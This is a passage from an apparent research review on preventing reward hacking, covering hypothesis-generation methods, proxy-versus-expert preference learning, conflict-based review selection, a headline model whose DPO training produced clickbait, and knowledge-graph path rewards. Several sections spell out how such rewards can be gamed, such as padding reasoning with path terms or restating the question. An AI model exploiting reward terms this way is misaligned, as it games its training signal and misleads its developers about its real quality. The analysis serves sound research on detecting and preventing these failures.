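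Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, automated the search with a method called HypoGeniC. It needs labelled examples, such as pairs of headlines with the more popular one marked, and works as a loop:

1. A language model reads a few examples and writes an initial bank of hypotheses about what determines the label.
2. For each new example, the algorithm selects the hypotheses with the highest rewards. The model predicts the label with each of them in turn.
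3. The algorithm updates the reward of each hypothesis it has just tried.
4. If enough hypotheses give the wrong answer, the example goes into a pool of failures.
5. When the pool is full, the model writes new hypotheses to explain the failures. The algorithm keeps the best of the old and new hypotheses, empties the pool and carries on.

The reward of a hypothesis is

accuracy so far + α · √(log t / n)

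where t is the number of training examples the loop has reached, n is the number on which it has tried this hypothesis, and α sets how strongly it favours hypotheses with few trials. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 100. A hypothesis that was right on 60 of 80 examples has a reward of 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.87. One that was right on only 7 of 10 has a reward of 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04, so it gets the next trial. This prevents the loop from discarding a good idea after a little bad luck.

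Every model found the rule in an artificial task where customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts. Picking the more popular of two headlines was much harder. With 200 training examples, the best single hypothesis was right between 55 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on which models wrote and applied it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The average gain over few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, was 3.3 percentage points. Of the three models, only Mixtral showed a statistically significant gain on headlines, and only at the 90 per cent confidence level.

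Zhou and colleagues also report 84.1 per cent accuracy on headlines when they pick the best hypothesis for each prediction afterwards, and they take this as a sign of quality. This is weak evidence, because three random guesses at a two-way question would include a correct answer 87.5 per cent of the time.

Their results on fake hotel reviews are more encouraging for the use of knowledge as a regulariser. When they moved from Chicago hotels to reviews from other cities and websites, accuracy with the hypotheses rose by an average of 3.3 points, while two models fine-tuned on labelled reviews, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, lost 11 and 10 points. The hypotheses transferred better than the patterns these models had learned, but Llama-2-7B was still the most accurate on the new reviews, at 78.7 per cent against 74.7 per cent for the best model using hypotheses.

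The loop has a serious weakness as a defence against reward hacking, because it scores a hypothesis by how well it predicts the label. If the labels come from clicks, the loop will keep "headlines with the word 'shocking' win" whenever those headlines do get more clicks. Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a feature causes clicks, because two headlines for the same article usually differ in several ways at once. A person still has to remove the surviving hypotheses that only describe the proxy. The same applies to any knowledge block built from hypotheses tested on clicks, including the one in *From What Works to Why It Works*.

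### Combining the literature with data

Published research could correct some of these faults, since its claims don't depend on one dataset. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined such research with HypoGeniC in *Literature Meets Data*. For each task, they collected up to ten papers by hand and had a language model summarise them and write hypotheses from the summaries. They then tried two ways of combining the literature with the data. In refinement, a model revises each new batch of hypotheses alternately, first using the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong and then using the papers. In union, half of a bank of 20 hypotheses comes from the papers and half from the data.

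The tasks were to detect fake hotel reviews, AI-written stories (two datasets) and stress in Reddit posts, and to pick the more persuasive of two texts. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave the hypotheses to GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B and measured the models' accuracy on data from a different source than the training examples. They didn't fine-tune either model, so the results show how useful the hypotheses are for classification, not whether they prevent reward hacking.

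They report that combining literature and data beat few-shot prompting by 8.97 percentage points, beat using literature alone by 15.75, and beat using data alone by 3.37. The gains are for whichever combined method scored highest for each dataset and model. The table gives the averages across all ten combinations of dataset and model, calculated from their reported accuracies.

| What the model received | Average accuracy (%) |
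|---|---|
| Instructions only | 64.2 |
| Three worked examples | 71.1 |
| Literature only, best of three tools each time | 64.3 |
| Data only | 76.7 |
| Literature and data, by refinement | 73.6 |
| Half literature, half data | 78.6 |
| Half literature, half refined | 73.2 |
| Best of the three combined methods each time | 80.1 |

Developers choosing one method in advance would have gained at most 1.9 points over using data alone, and would have lost about 3 points with either method that used refinement. Most of that loss came from the AI-written stories, where refinement lowered accuracy by 13.64 points, while on the other three datasets it raised accuracy by an average of 3.92 points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the papers on the story task contained little about features a reader could recognise, so revising good hypotheses to fit those papers made them worse. The union was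 safer because it left the data-driven hypotheses unchanged.

The literature did contribute something new. People who compared pairs of hypotheses, one from each source, judged that the second added meaningful information in 84 per cent of pairs about fake reviews and 80 per cent of pairs about AI-written stories. Consulting three of the hypotheses also helped participants do the tasks. They identified AI-written stories 73 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent without the hypotheses, and their accuracy on fake reviews rose from 57 to 65 per cent. Only 60 people took part, and the researchers had picked the three hypotheses partly for their effect on a model's accuracy.

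In a further test, one model applied hypotheses that the other had written. Accuracy often changed little, but in one case it fell by 24 points. Developers should therefore test a knowledge block on the model that will read it during training.

### When a few expert labels are enough

Expert labels avoid the problem of testing knowledge against the proxy, but developers seldom have many. For example, they may have a few hundred labels from experienced doctors and a hundred thousand from students. If they pool the two, the students' labels dominate and the model learns to answer like a student. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) asked when the students' labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed.

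The method uses a model with an encoder, which turns a prompt into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into probabilities over answers. Developers first train the model on the proxy data with DPO. They then freeze the encoder and decoder and use the expert data to train a small adapter between them, which corrects the numbers before they reach the decoder. The model only has to learn this correction from the expert labels, because it has already learned to read a question and write an answer from the proxy labels.

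In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues prove that such an adapter exists if four conditions hold. They illustrate the conditions with two similar patients who wake up with headaches. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, but an experienced doctor knows that a headache on waking can be a sign of something serious and orders a blood test.

The two doctors must group patients in the same way, so that two patients get the same advice from the expert exactly when they get the same advice from the student. Here each doctor gives both patients the same advice, so one correction, from painkillers to a blood test, fixes both cases. But if the student also prescribes painkillers for evening headaches, and the expert agrees, no correction based on the student's advice alone can be right for both morning and evening headaches. The model would have to learn the difference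 from the expert labels.

The expert must also recommend only actions that students already take at least sometimes. For example, students must order blood tests for some patients, even if they choose the wrong patients. Otherwise, a decoder trained on their choices may be unable to recommend a blood test, and the adapter can't add that ability.

Another condition is that a few numbers can describe the whole range of advice. Medical advice might meet this condition, since sensible answers to patients are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. For instance, two numbers might describe how urgent a case is and how much testing it needs. If the advice varied in thousands of independent ways, the adapter would be large, and learning it could take as many expert labels as starting from scratch.

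Finally, small differences in the student's advice must not correspond to large differences in the expert's. If the student prescribes 10 and 11 milligrams to two patients and the expert prescribes 12 and 14, the correction is easy to learn. If the expert prescribes 12 and 80, a slight error in modelling the student becomes a dangerous error in the dose, and the developers need many more expert labels to find where the jump occurs.

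Under these conditions, the number of expert labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as

(c · √D / ε)^D

where D is the number of numbers needed to describe the advice, ε is the permitted error and c is a constant. Without proxy data, a similar formula applies, but D is replaced by the number of dimensions needed to represent the prompts, which is usually much larger. If c/ε is 10, the expression equals 200 for two dimensions and a million billion for ten. The absolute numbers mean little, because the formulas are worst-case guarantees and assume that the first stage has learned its part perfectly. The 2024 version contains no experiments.

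In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues replace the conditions on grouping and small differences with a weaker requirement that the expert's answers to two prompts differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the proxy's answers. The student may then distinguish patients whom the expert would treat alike, but must still treat patients differently whenever the expert would. The slides also give a toy example that meets the conditions, in which the proxy's preferences are the same as the expert's but weaker.

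The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proxy data may still help when one fails. Zhu and colleagues think medical students could plausibly meet them and that crowd workers with no medical training would not. Developers could check whether proxy raters meet the conditions by giving them and experts the same small set of questions, then looking for cases that only the experts distinguish. A badly hacked proxy would fail this check. If its best policy is to give every patient the same reassuring answer, that policy loses the distinctions that the expert's correction depends on.

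### Choosing which cases people should review

The value of expert time also depends on which cases the experts see. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) send people the cases where the reference policy (their "base model") disagrees most with the proxy reward. Such a conflict may mean that the proxy reflects knowledge the base model lacks, or that both lack the relevant knowledge. The method can't distinguish these possibilities, so it uses outside feedback on all strong conflicts.

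For each prompt, the base model writes several responses. The algorithm ranks them once by the base model's probabilities and once by the proxy reward, then calculates

rank agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

which runs from −1 to 1. It also gives each response y a conflict score:

conflict(y) = | standardised r(y) − standardised log q(y) |

where r is the proxy reward and q is the base model's probability. Standardising means subtracting the average for that prompt's responses and dividing by their standard deviation, which puts the two measures on the same scale. Prompts with low rank agreement and a high average conflict go to reviewers, starting with the highest conflict if there are too many. Developers then retrain the reward model on the reviewers' judgements, fine-tune the language model with it, and repeat the process if they wish.

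In the three-headline example, the reference policy ranks the headlines A, B, C, and the order by clicks is the reverse, so the rank agreement is −1. The conflict scores are 2.17 for A, 0.44 for B and 2.61 for C. C, the "shocking" headline, has the highest score, so the method would flag the right case for a reviewer.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness, using a base model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 1 billion. For safety, they trained the two on largely different categories of harm to create gaps in their knowledge. They used other reward models and GPT-4o in place of human reviewers. On their safety measure, where lower is better, training on the original reward model scored 3.92. Adding GPT-4o's feedback on randomly chosen responses lowered the score to −1.46, and feedback on the same number of high-conflict responses lowered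 it to −3.53. Feedback on high-conflict responses also gave better helpfulness results than feedback on random ones.

A stricter conflict threshold gave better results even though it selected fewer cases, which the paper attributes to selecting more extreme conflicts. But random samples of matching size also gave their best results at the strictest threshold, so something other than the severity of the conflicts must explain part of the improvement.

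The method depends on the base model being right where it agrees with the proxy. If the reference policy in the headline example had already favoured C, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 for A, B and C, the rank agreement would be 1 and C's conflict score would fall to 0.28. No reviewer would then see C, the "shocking" headline, even though training on clicks would make it more common still.

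## What happened when a headline writer was trained on tested hypotheses?

Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou of the Yale School of Management fine-tuned a language model to write headlines using Upworthy's A/B tests. They compared standard fine-tuning with fine-tuning on a knowledge block, K, of hypotheses about why people click. Standard fine-tuning produced headlines full of clickbait. Fine-tuning with K produced less clickbait, and human evaluators preferred its headlines by a modest margin. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) calls the knowledge a "regularizer". The evidence for this is promising but incomplete, partly because the researchers drew K from the same tests from which the standard model learned to write clickbait.

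### The Upworthy tests

Upworthy tested its articles before promoting them. Editors made several "packages" for an article, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short description, and the website randomly picked one to show in each browser session. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes an archive of 150,817 packages. The archive records how many sessions received each package and how many of those sessions included a click. On average, a package had about 3,600 views, and 1.5 per cent of views led to a click.

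At such low click rates, a single test is unreliable. Sudhir gives the example of two headlines for an article on the death penalty. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the other got 26 from 2,974. He attributes the second headline's 38 per cent higher click rate to framing. But if the headlines were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27 per cent of the time. Upworthy would have needed roughly 20,000 views of each headline for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

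DPO learns only which headline won, so it would treat this pair as a clear win unless someone filtered it out. The abstract and slides give no rule for choosing pairs. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained models to predict winners from the same archive. In each test, they looked for the most clearly separated pair of headlines with the same image and opening paragraph. In the later part of the archive, only 67 per cent of the tests they used had a pair with a statistically significant difference.

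Editors also decided when to stop a test while watching the running totals, which can favour a headline that is ahead by luck. The audience changed between tests too. Upworthy staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could briefly make up most of the participants. In a properly randomised test, such a shift affects all packages equally.

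That protection probably failed in the tests from June 2013 to January 2014 that the archive's curators now flag. Matias (2024) suspects the cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have served everyone the same package until the stored copy expired, then served another package to the next group of visitors. If the audience changed in between, the test compared audiences as well as headlines. The problem came to light because some packages had received noticeably more views than others in the same test. Matias, Munger and colleagues report in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024) that 7,004 tests may be affected.

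The fault is unlikely to explain the clickbait, because it adds noise to comparisons but gives no obvious advantage to a word like "shocking". Earlier findings also held up without the suspect tests. Still, Jung and An dropped those tests, as the curators advise. The abstract of *From What Works to Why It Works* doesn't mention whether Wang, Sudhir and Zhou did.

The study used 23,437 headlines, far fewer than the archive contains. The researchers also collected the articles' text from the web, and the archive's curators warn that such material is available for only some tests. This may explain the smaller number. If so, the sample favours articles that remained online, which may differ from the rest.

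### Building the knowledge block

The researchers first gave small batches of headline pairs to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, and asked it why one headline in each pair did better than the other. Sudhir calls this step abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* gives some of the model's explanations: emotional framing creates urgency, narrative intrigue holds attention, and concrete details build credibility.

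Almost any explanation can fit a few noisy pairs, so the researchers tested each hypothesis across the full training distribution by measuring how much it improved the headlines a model generated. HypoGeniC instead keeps hypotheses that predict the winner. "Longer headlines win" might predict winners fairly well but lead a writing model to pad its headlines. A test on generated headlines can catch this, provided the measure of quality penalises padding.

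The archive has no clicks for newly generated headlines, so something else had to score them. The abstract refers only to "generation quality". Sudhir's slides show "catchiness" scores, on which an untuned model gets 12 to 25 per cent, but don't explain where they come from. The choice of scorer matters because a scoring model trained on the same clicks could itself favour "shocking", and would then favour hypotheses that encourage it.

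Finally, the researchers searched for the best combination of hypotheses. Two hypotheses may each help alone but repeat or contradict each other, and 20 candidates can form more than a million sets. Searching many sets for the highest score also optimises against the scorer, which carries the same risk as best-of-n sampling. The risk is easier to manage here because a person can read and correct the resulting text. Neither the abstract nor the slides give the wording of K or the number of hypotheses in it.

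The abstract names curiosity gaps, details relevant to the audience, and protagonist framing, which presents the story through a central character. The curiosity gap is an awkward defence against clickbait, because a headline can withhold something the reader wants to know even if the article never supplies the answer. Headline D in the earlier example promises a revelation that isn't in the article, and it would fit a hypothesis about curiosity gaps very well. Whether K discourages such headlines depends on its exact wording.

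### Fine-tuning with K

The researchers then fine-tuned the model with DPO, conditioning it on K. The pairs, their winners and the form of the loss are the same as in standard DPO, and only the text given to the model before each headline differs.

In the abstract, the researchers say that beta constrains how far the model moves from its reference policy and that K constrains where it moves. "Constrains" is a little strong for K, because the loss doesn't penalise headlines that are inconsistent with it. The model can still raise the probability of "shocking" if headlines with that word tend to win. The researchers also don't say in the abstract whether the reference policy is given K, which determines whether K changes the best policy.

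K may also be in the prompt when the trained model writes new headlines. *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why* (Sudhir, 2026) describes the system as combining hypotheses with performance data when it generates content. If so, some of the benefit could come from the good instructions the model has as it writes.

### What changed in the headlines

Under standard fine-tuning, the share of headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent. Hyperbole also increased. Sudhir reports that the model overused its five most common words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most common. By his count, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as frequent.

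A modest advantage in clicks could be enough to cause this. The odds of a headline containing "shocking" rose by a factor of about 110. Under the exponential solution, if all "shocking" headlines had the same reward advantage over all others, that advantage would be β · log 110, or 4.7β. "Shocking" headlines would then win 62 per cent of comparisons if β were 0.1, and 91 per cent if it were 0.5. The abstract doesn't give β, so we can't tell whether the model was following a small but real preference under a weak penalty or had exaggerated a chance pattern in the data.

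Fine-tuning with K reduced clickbait and hyperbole and preserved more of the vocabulary, although the method targeted none of these directly. The abstract doesn't report how often this model wrote "shocking", so the size of the reduction is unclear.

Two reports of how people judged the headlines give different figures. They may describe different versions of the study, so the table lists them separately.

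| | *From What Works to Why It Works* | ScienceBlog |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the headline from training with K | 38% | 44% |
| Preferred the headline from standard fine-tuning | 31.5% | about 30% |
| Preferred the original human headline | not given | about 30% |
| Number of evaluators | not given | about 150 |

The remaining 30.5 per cent of choices are unexplained in the abstract. Of the choices that went to one of the two fine-tuned models, 55 per cent were for the one trained with K. This is a real improvement if the statistics are sound, but many readers would still pick the other model's headline.

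The reported p-value is below 0.001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if evaluators had no preference between the two models. Reaching that p-value with a gap of 6.5 percentage points would take about 1,800 independent judgements. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, as do different people's judgements of the same headline. A proper test should allow for both, but the abstract doesn't describe the test.

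If the missing 30.5 per cent went to the original human headlines, as the ScienceBlog account would suggest, the standard model did about as well as Upworthy's writers, and evaluators penalised its clickbait only slightly. However, participants in the evaluation that ScienceBlog describes found conventional AI headlines catchy but suspicious, and said they felt like traps. Asking evaluators only to pick the best headline can miss such reservations.

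K helped most when training data were scarce. Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with only 25 per cent of the A/B tests. According to ScienceBlog, the model trained with K often matched models trained on far more data. This would make the method useful to firms that can't run thousands of experiments.

### Other sources of knowledge

The researchers compared K with human expertise, hypotheses that a language model supplied without seeing the data, four existing methods for generating hypotheses, and a direct penalty on clickbait. None of these alternatives improved every measure at once.

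K may not have been best on every measure. An alternative may have produced more engaging headlines than K but lost vocabulary, or produced less clickbait but duller headlines. The abstract doesn't list all the measures or give separate scores. With more measures, an alternative is more likely to fail on at least one.

Banerjee and Urminsky found that research and industry advice was sometimes wrong about the direction of an effect, which makes the failure of human expertise less surprising. But the comparison may also have favoured K. The researchers selected its hypotheses by their effect on generated headlines, then searched for the best combination. To find out whether human ideas were worse, they would need to select the experts' hypotheses in the same way, and the abstract doesn't indicate that they did.

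The same concern applies to the four hypothesis generators, which the abstract doesn't name. If they selected hypotheses for their accuracy in predicting winners, as HypoGeniC does, their poorer results might show that testing hypotheses on generated text helps, but would show little about the quality of the hypotheses each method could propose.

### Is this knowledge external?

The abstract describes K as "discovered endogenously", that is, from within the A/B data. K still meets the definition of external domain knowledge used here, because it consists of written claims about readers that are separate from the click counts and that a person can check. But the evidence for those claims is not independent of the proxy, so they may share its flaws.

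K does draw on one outside source, the reasoning model's pretraining, which covered curiosity, stories and credibility before the model was given any Upworthy headlines. The headlines alone would not have supplied the concept of a protagonist, for example, but the tests helped select which of these ideas applied to headlines.

Putting the ideas into words also limits the patterns they can capture. DPO can adjust millions of parameters to fit accidental patterns in thousands of pairs, whereas a short list of hypotheses can express only a few general patterns. Hypotheses that depend on the quirks of particular articles are likely to fail when the researchers test them across the training data.

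A short list can still contain an exploit, since "use the word 'shocking'" is only a few words long. The reasoning model's tendency to propose psychological explanations instead of lists of words helps keep exploits out of K, as does anyone who reads K before training, though the abstract doesn't mention a human review.

Sudhir suggests that firms without A/B tests could take their knowledge from journals or managers' experience. Such knowledge would be more clearly external, since its evidence would come from outside the firm's own click data. But it resembles the human-expertise alternative that failed to improve every measure in his study. The study therefore supports generating hypotheses from data and testing them on generated headlines more than it supports importing knowledge from elsewhere.

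### Preferences, clicks and old headlines

Evaluators' preferences can differ from clicks, since a reader may dislike clickbait and still click on it. Preferences are useful for judging whether K prevents reward hacking because they are separate from the proxy and may be closer to the true reward. But they are a weak substitute for a live test of whether K makes headlines more engaging in practice, and none of the summaries of the study mentions such a test.

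Jung and An asked an 8-billion-parameter model which of two headlines it would click on as a reader, and it picked the one that had won the real test 53.7 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on click records, it picked the winner 86.5 per cent of the time. Headlines with question marks tended to lose in the real tests, but the model tended to choose them when asked which it would click on. Jung and An did not test people's stated preferences, so human evaluators may do better than the model did.

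If the engagement scores in the headline study came from a prompted language model, they may be a poor guide to the size of any gain. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) compared model responses with Upworthy's human results and found that the raw responses recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on people. Calibrating the responses against human data corrected the shortfall, but this works for new headlines only if the relationship between model responses and human behaviour stays the same. They argue that this assumption is hardest to justify where replacing human participants would be most useful.

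Training the scorer on clicks would bring its judgements closer to readers' behaviour, but would again risk rewarding clickbait. In Jung and An's experiments, even the best click-trained model picked the top headline only 47 per cent of the time, from sets averaging about four headlines. The researchers could learn more by using a click-trained scorer to measure engagement and a separate judge to check whether each headline is faithful to the article.

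Neither kind of scorer would capture the effect of repetition. Each A/B test recorded the response to one set of packages, and the archive contains no data on individual readers, so nobody can use it to check whether a reader who clicked on "shocking" ten times stopped trusting the site. A word that appears in 0.7 per cent of headlines may attract attention partly because it is rare. At 43.7 per cent, a frequency the tests don't cover, it might lose that effect or drive readers away.

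Upworthy's history suggests that this is a practical concern. Other publishers copied its headline style, and in March 2015 one of its founders jokingly apologised for breaking the internet. In 2016, Facebook changed its ranking to show less content in styles associated with Upworthy, as Matias and colleagues recount. The archive ends in April 2015, before that change. Some hypotheses in K may describe lasting features of human curiosity, while others may describe what was new on social media in 2014. A test on recent headlines from another publisher would help tell them apart.

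### Why might K help?

K doesn't change the preference pairs, so they still contain any click advantage that "shocking" has. The abstract and slides report that K helps but include no experiment that isolates the reason, so the explanations below are inferences from the mathematics and the pattern of results.

One possibility is that K improves the headlines from which training starts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best attainable gain in reward can be written as a covariance under the starting model. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The same algebra gives the change in true reward. Let u(y) be the true reward of headline y, and let

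m(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

be the factor by which the exponential solution multiplies that headline's probability. Under the reference policy q, the average of m is 1. The expected true reward after training is the average of u · m under q, so

change in expected true reward = covariance of u and m under q

Training therefore helps when the reference policy's good headlines tend to get larger multipliers than its bad ones. Changing the reference policy can change the sign of this covariance even with the same rewards.

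In the three-headline example at a beta of 0.5, the covariance is −0.32 without K. With the sound K it is +0.09, because the reference policy rarely writes the "shocking" headline and most of the contrast is between the plain headline and the specific one. With the mistaken K it is −0.78. Training on the same clicks therefore improves the headlines with the sound K but damages them in the other two cases. This explanation holds only if the reference policy is given K, and the benefit of K fades as beta gets smaller.

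K may also change what the model learns from limited data. A winning headline may contain "shocking", but it may also be more specific than its rival or tell a better story, so the model could learn to favour it in several ways. If K is in the prompt, the model can fit some of these wins by following K more closely, which may be easier than learning about specificity from the pairs alone. The model could then rely less on individual words.

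This would fit the finding that K helps most when data are scarce. With few pairs, a word can appear to win by luck, and K gives the model a better guess about which patterns will last. These accidental advantages average out as more pairs are added, leaving less for K to correct.

But an exploit that attracts clicks would not average out. More data would make its advantage clearer, and DPO would learn it whether or not K was in the prompt. If K's benefit shrinks as data accumulate, some of it probably comes from preventing overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. Overfitting is worth preventing, but it is a different problem from a proxy that rewards the wrong thing. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often each model wrote "shocking" at different amounts of data, and whether the word won more clicks in tests the model had not seen.

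It's also possible that K helps mainly as an instruction when the model writes a headline. The researchers could check this by giving K to the untuned model and to the model with standard fine-tuning, neither of which is among the alternatives in the abstract. They could also train the model with K and then remove K from the prompt. If "shocking" became common again, the model would have learned the exploit anyway, and K would only have been suppressing it. If the headlines stayed varied and specific, K would have changed what the model learned from the clicks.

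## Can a database of established facts keep the reward honest?

In the headline study, the hypotheses came from the same click data used to train the standard model, which learned to write clickbait. A knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between pairs of entities, can supply knowledge that doesn't come from the proxy. Researchers have used these graphs to reward models for reasoning with the right facts, and the models answered more questions correctly. There is much less evidence that the reward prevents hacking, partly because it depends only on which terms the model mentions.

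### Turning a chain of facts into a reward

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms and the relationships between them. Each fact in the graph has three parts, such as "etoposide", "may treat" and "Ewing's sarcoma". Facts that share an entity form a path, and each link in the path is called a hop. A language model turns each path into a multiple-choice question, so every question comes with a correct option and a path that is supposed to support it.

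One of their test questions is about a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. Chemotherapy that includes etoposide has made it hard for her to eat, and her oncologist is considering a treatment to improve her nutrition and muscle mass. The question asks what the oncologist should consider most. The correct option is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need effective contraception. The path has five hops:

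1. Etoposide may treat Ewing's sarcoma.
2. Etoposide may treat brain tumours.
3. Hydroxycarbamide may treat brain tumours.
4. Pregnancy may be a reason to avoid hydroxycarbamide.
5. Pregnancy may be a reason to avoid oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid.

The trained model chose the correct option. Its reasoning mentioned Ewing's sarcoma, etoposide, pregnancy and oxandrolone, but not brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Neither was relevant, because the patient has no brain tumour and nobody has suggested giving her hydroxycarbamide.

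During training, a program compares the terms in the model's reasoning with the terms in the path:

coverage = path terms that appear in the reasoning / all path terms

path reward = the smaller of 1.2 · coverage + 0.3 and 1.5

The 0.3 applies only if at least two terms match, and a penalty for repetitive text can reduce the total. The model also gets 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the earlier notation, the path reward is a reward term g with a weight of 1.

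If each entity counts as one term, the response about the girl with Ewing's sarcoma covers four of the six terms and would earn 1.1 for the path and 0.1 for the answer. Mentioning brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide would raise the total from 1.2 to 1.6 without improving the reasoning. Ewing's sarcoma and etoposide are both in the question, so a model could earn 0.7 in path reward just by restating the question.

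### Results on longer chains

Kansal and Jha generated 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate worked reasoning and answers for 19,660 of these questions. They then used the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions with paths of two to five hops.

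The 14-billion-parameter model answered 83.6 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for a model trained by imitation on all 24,660 questions. It led by 7.5 percentage points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although neither model had trained on paths that long. It answered 89.3 per cent of the five-hop questions correctly, more than the much larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

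Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned to combine facts into longer chains. But it did better on five-hop questions than on shorter ones, which suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. The Ewing's sarcoma question, for example, has a five-hop path, yet its answer depends mostly on the last fact.

The 14-billion-parameter comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the path reward from that of reinforcement learning in general, but the tests on an 8-billion-parameter model do.

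| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on answers (0.1 or −1) | 79.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning on paths only | 79.3 |
| Then on paths and answers (0.1 or −1) | 82.2 |
| Then on answers (1 or 0) | 79.5 |
| Then on paths and answers (1 or 0) | 68.0 |

Rewarding answers alone produced 8.7 points of the improvement, and adding the path reward produced another 2.7. With the more usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. When Kansal and Jha skipped the imitation stage, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points across all three training sizes. The knowledge in the graph was the same each time, so its benefit depended heavily on the rest of the training.

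### Gating and capping the credit

Under this reward, a wrong answer that mentions every entity in the path scores 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none scores 0.1. Kansal and Jha had the model write only two responses per question. GRPO normally divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's rewards, so with two responses only their ranking matters. Training on this pair would therefore make the wrong answer more likely. Such pairs should be rare, since the wrong answer must mention almost all the entities and the right answer very few. A more common problem is that training favours whichever of two wrong answers contains more of the right terms.

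Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, changed the reward to deal with this. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The path reward becomes

path reward = the smaller of 0.8 · coverage + 0.3 and 0.8

and it is gated, meaning that the model receives it only if the answer is correct. As before, the 0.3 requires two matching terms, and repetition reduces the credit. The cap of 0.8 takes effect once coverage reaches 62.5 per cent.

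The table shows how both rewards score possible responses to the Ewing's sarcoma question, excluding penalties for length and repetition. Each of the last two columns shows the neuroscience version with a different safeguard removed.

| Response | Kansal and Jha | Stephen and Jha | No gate | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all six entities | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Right answer, four entities | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.83 |
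| Right answer, no entities | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, all six entities | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong answer, no entities | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Even without the gate, the larger answer reward and the cap ensure that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The gate matters when all the responses to a question are wrong. It gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Otherwise, GRPO would reinforce whichever wrong response mentioned the most entities.

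The cap removes the incentive to mention every entity. The response that covered four of the six already earns the full 0.8, so adding hydroxycarbamide would not increase the reward. The right answer with no supporting entities still earns 1, because these safeguards don't detect lucky guesses.

Stephen and Jha also subtract up to 1 point for very long responses, since a model could keep writing until it happened to mention the right terms. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its state after the imitation stage. Their description of the reward includes the gate, but their pseudocode omits it, so it's unclear whether they used it in training.

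Stephen and Jha trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one-hop and two-hop questions and tested it on 1,000 questions each of three, four and five hops. Average accuracy rose from 78.1 to 87.3 per cent with imitation, then to 89.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training on the subject, scored 84.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning added 2.0 points at three hops, 1.6 at four and 3.2 at five. They take the larger gain at five hops as a sign that path rewards help most with long chains, but with 1,000 questions at each length, chance could easily explain the difference. They didn't train a model on the answer reward alone, so how much of the 2.2-point average gain came from the path reward is unknown.

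### Can naming the right entities be an exploit?

Kansal and Jha argue on their project page for *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* that a model whose reasoning mentions the correct entities and relations has demonstrably engaged with the right steps. But the coverage formula compares sets of terms drawn from the entities, ignoring their order, the relations between them and any "not" in the sentence, so "avoid oxandrolone in pregnancy" and "give oxandrolone in pregnancy" would earn the same credit.

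The model's answer to the Ewing's sarcoma question says that the 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age" while explaining why she needs contraception. This reward misses that kind of mistake. Similarly, Stephen and Jha found that their trained model sometimes identified the right entities but got the relation wrong, for example by describing a modulating connection as an inhibiting one, which would not lower its path reward.

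Coverage also doesn't penalise irrelevant terms. A model that can't identify the drug on the path could list ten, and only the limits on length and repetition would discourage this. Also scoring the fraction of medical terms in the reasoning that belong to the path would make this harder, but it would penalise sensible discussion of the wrong options.

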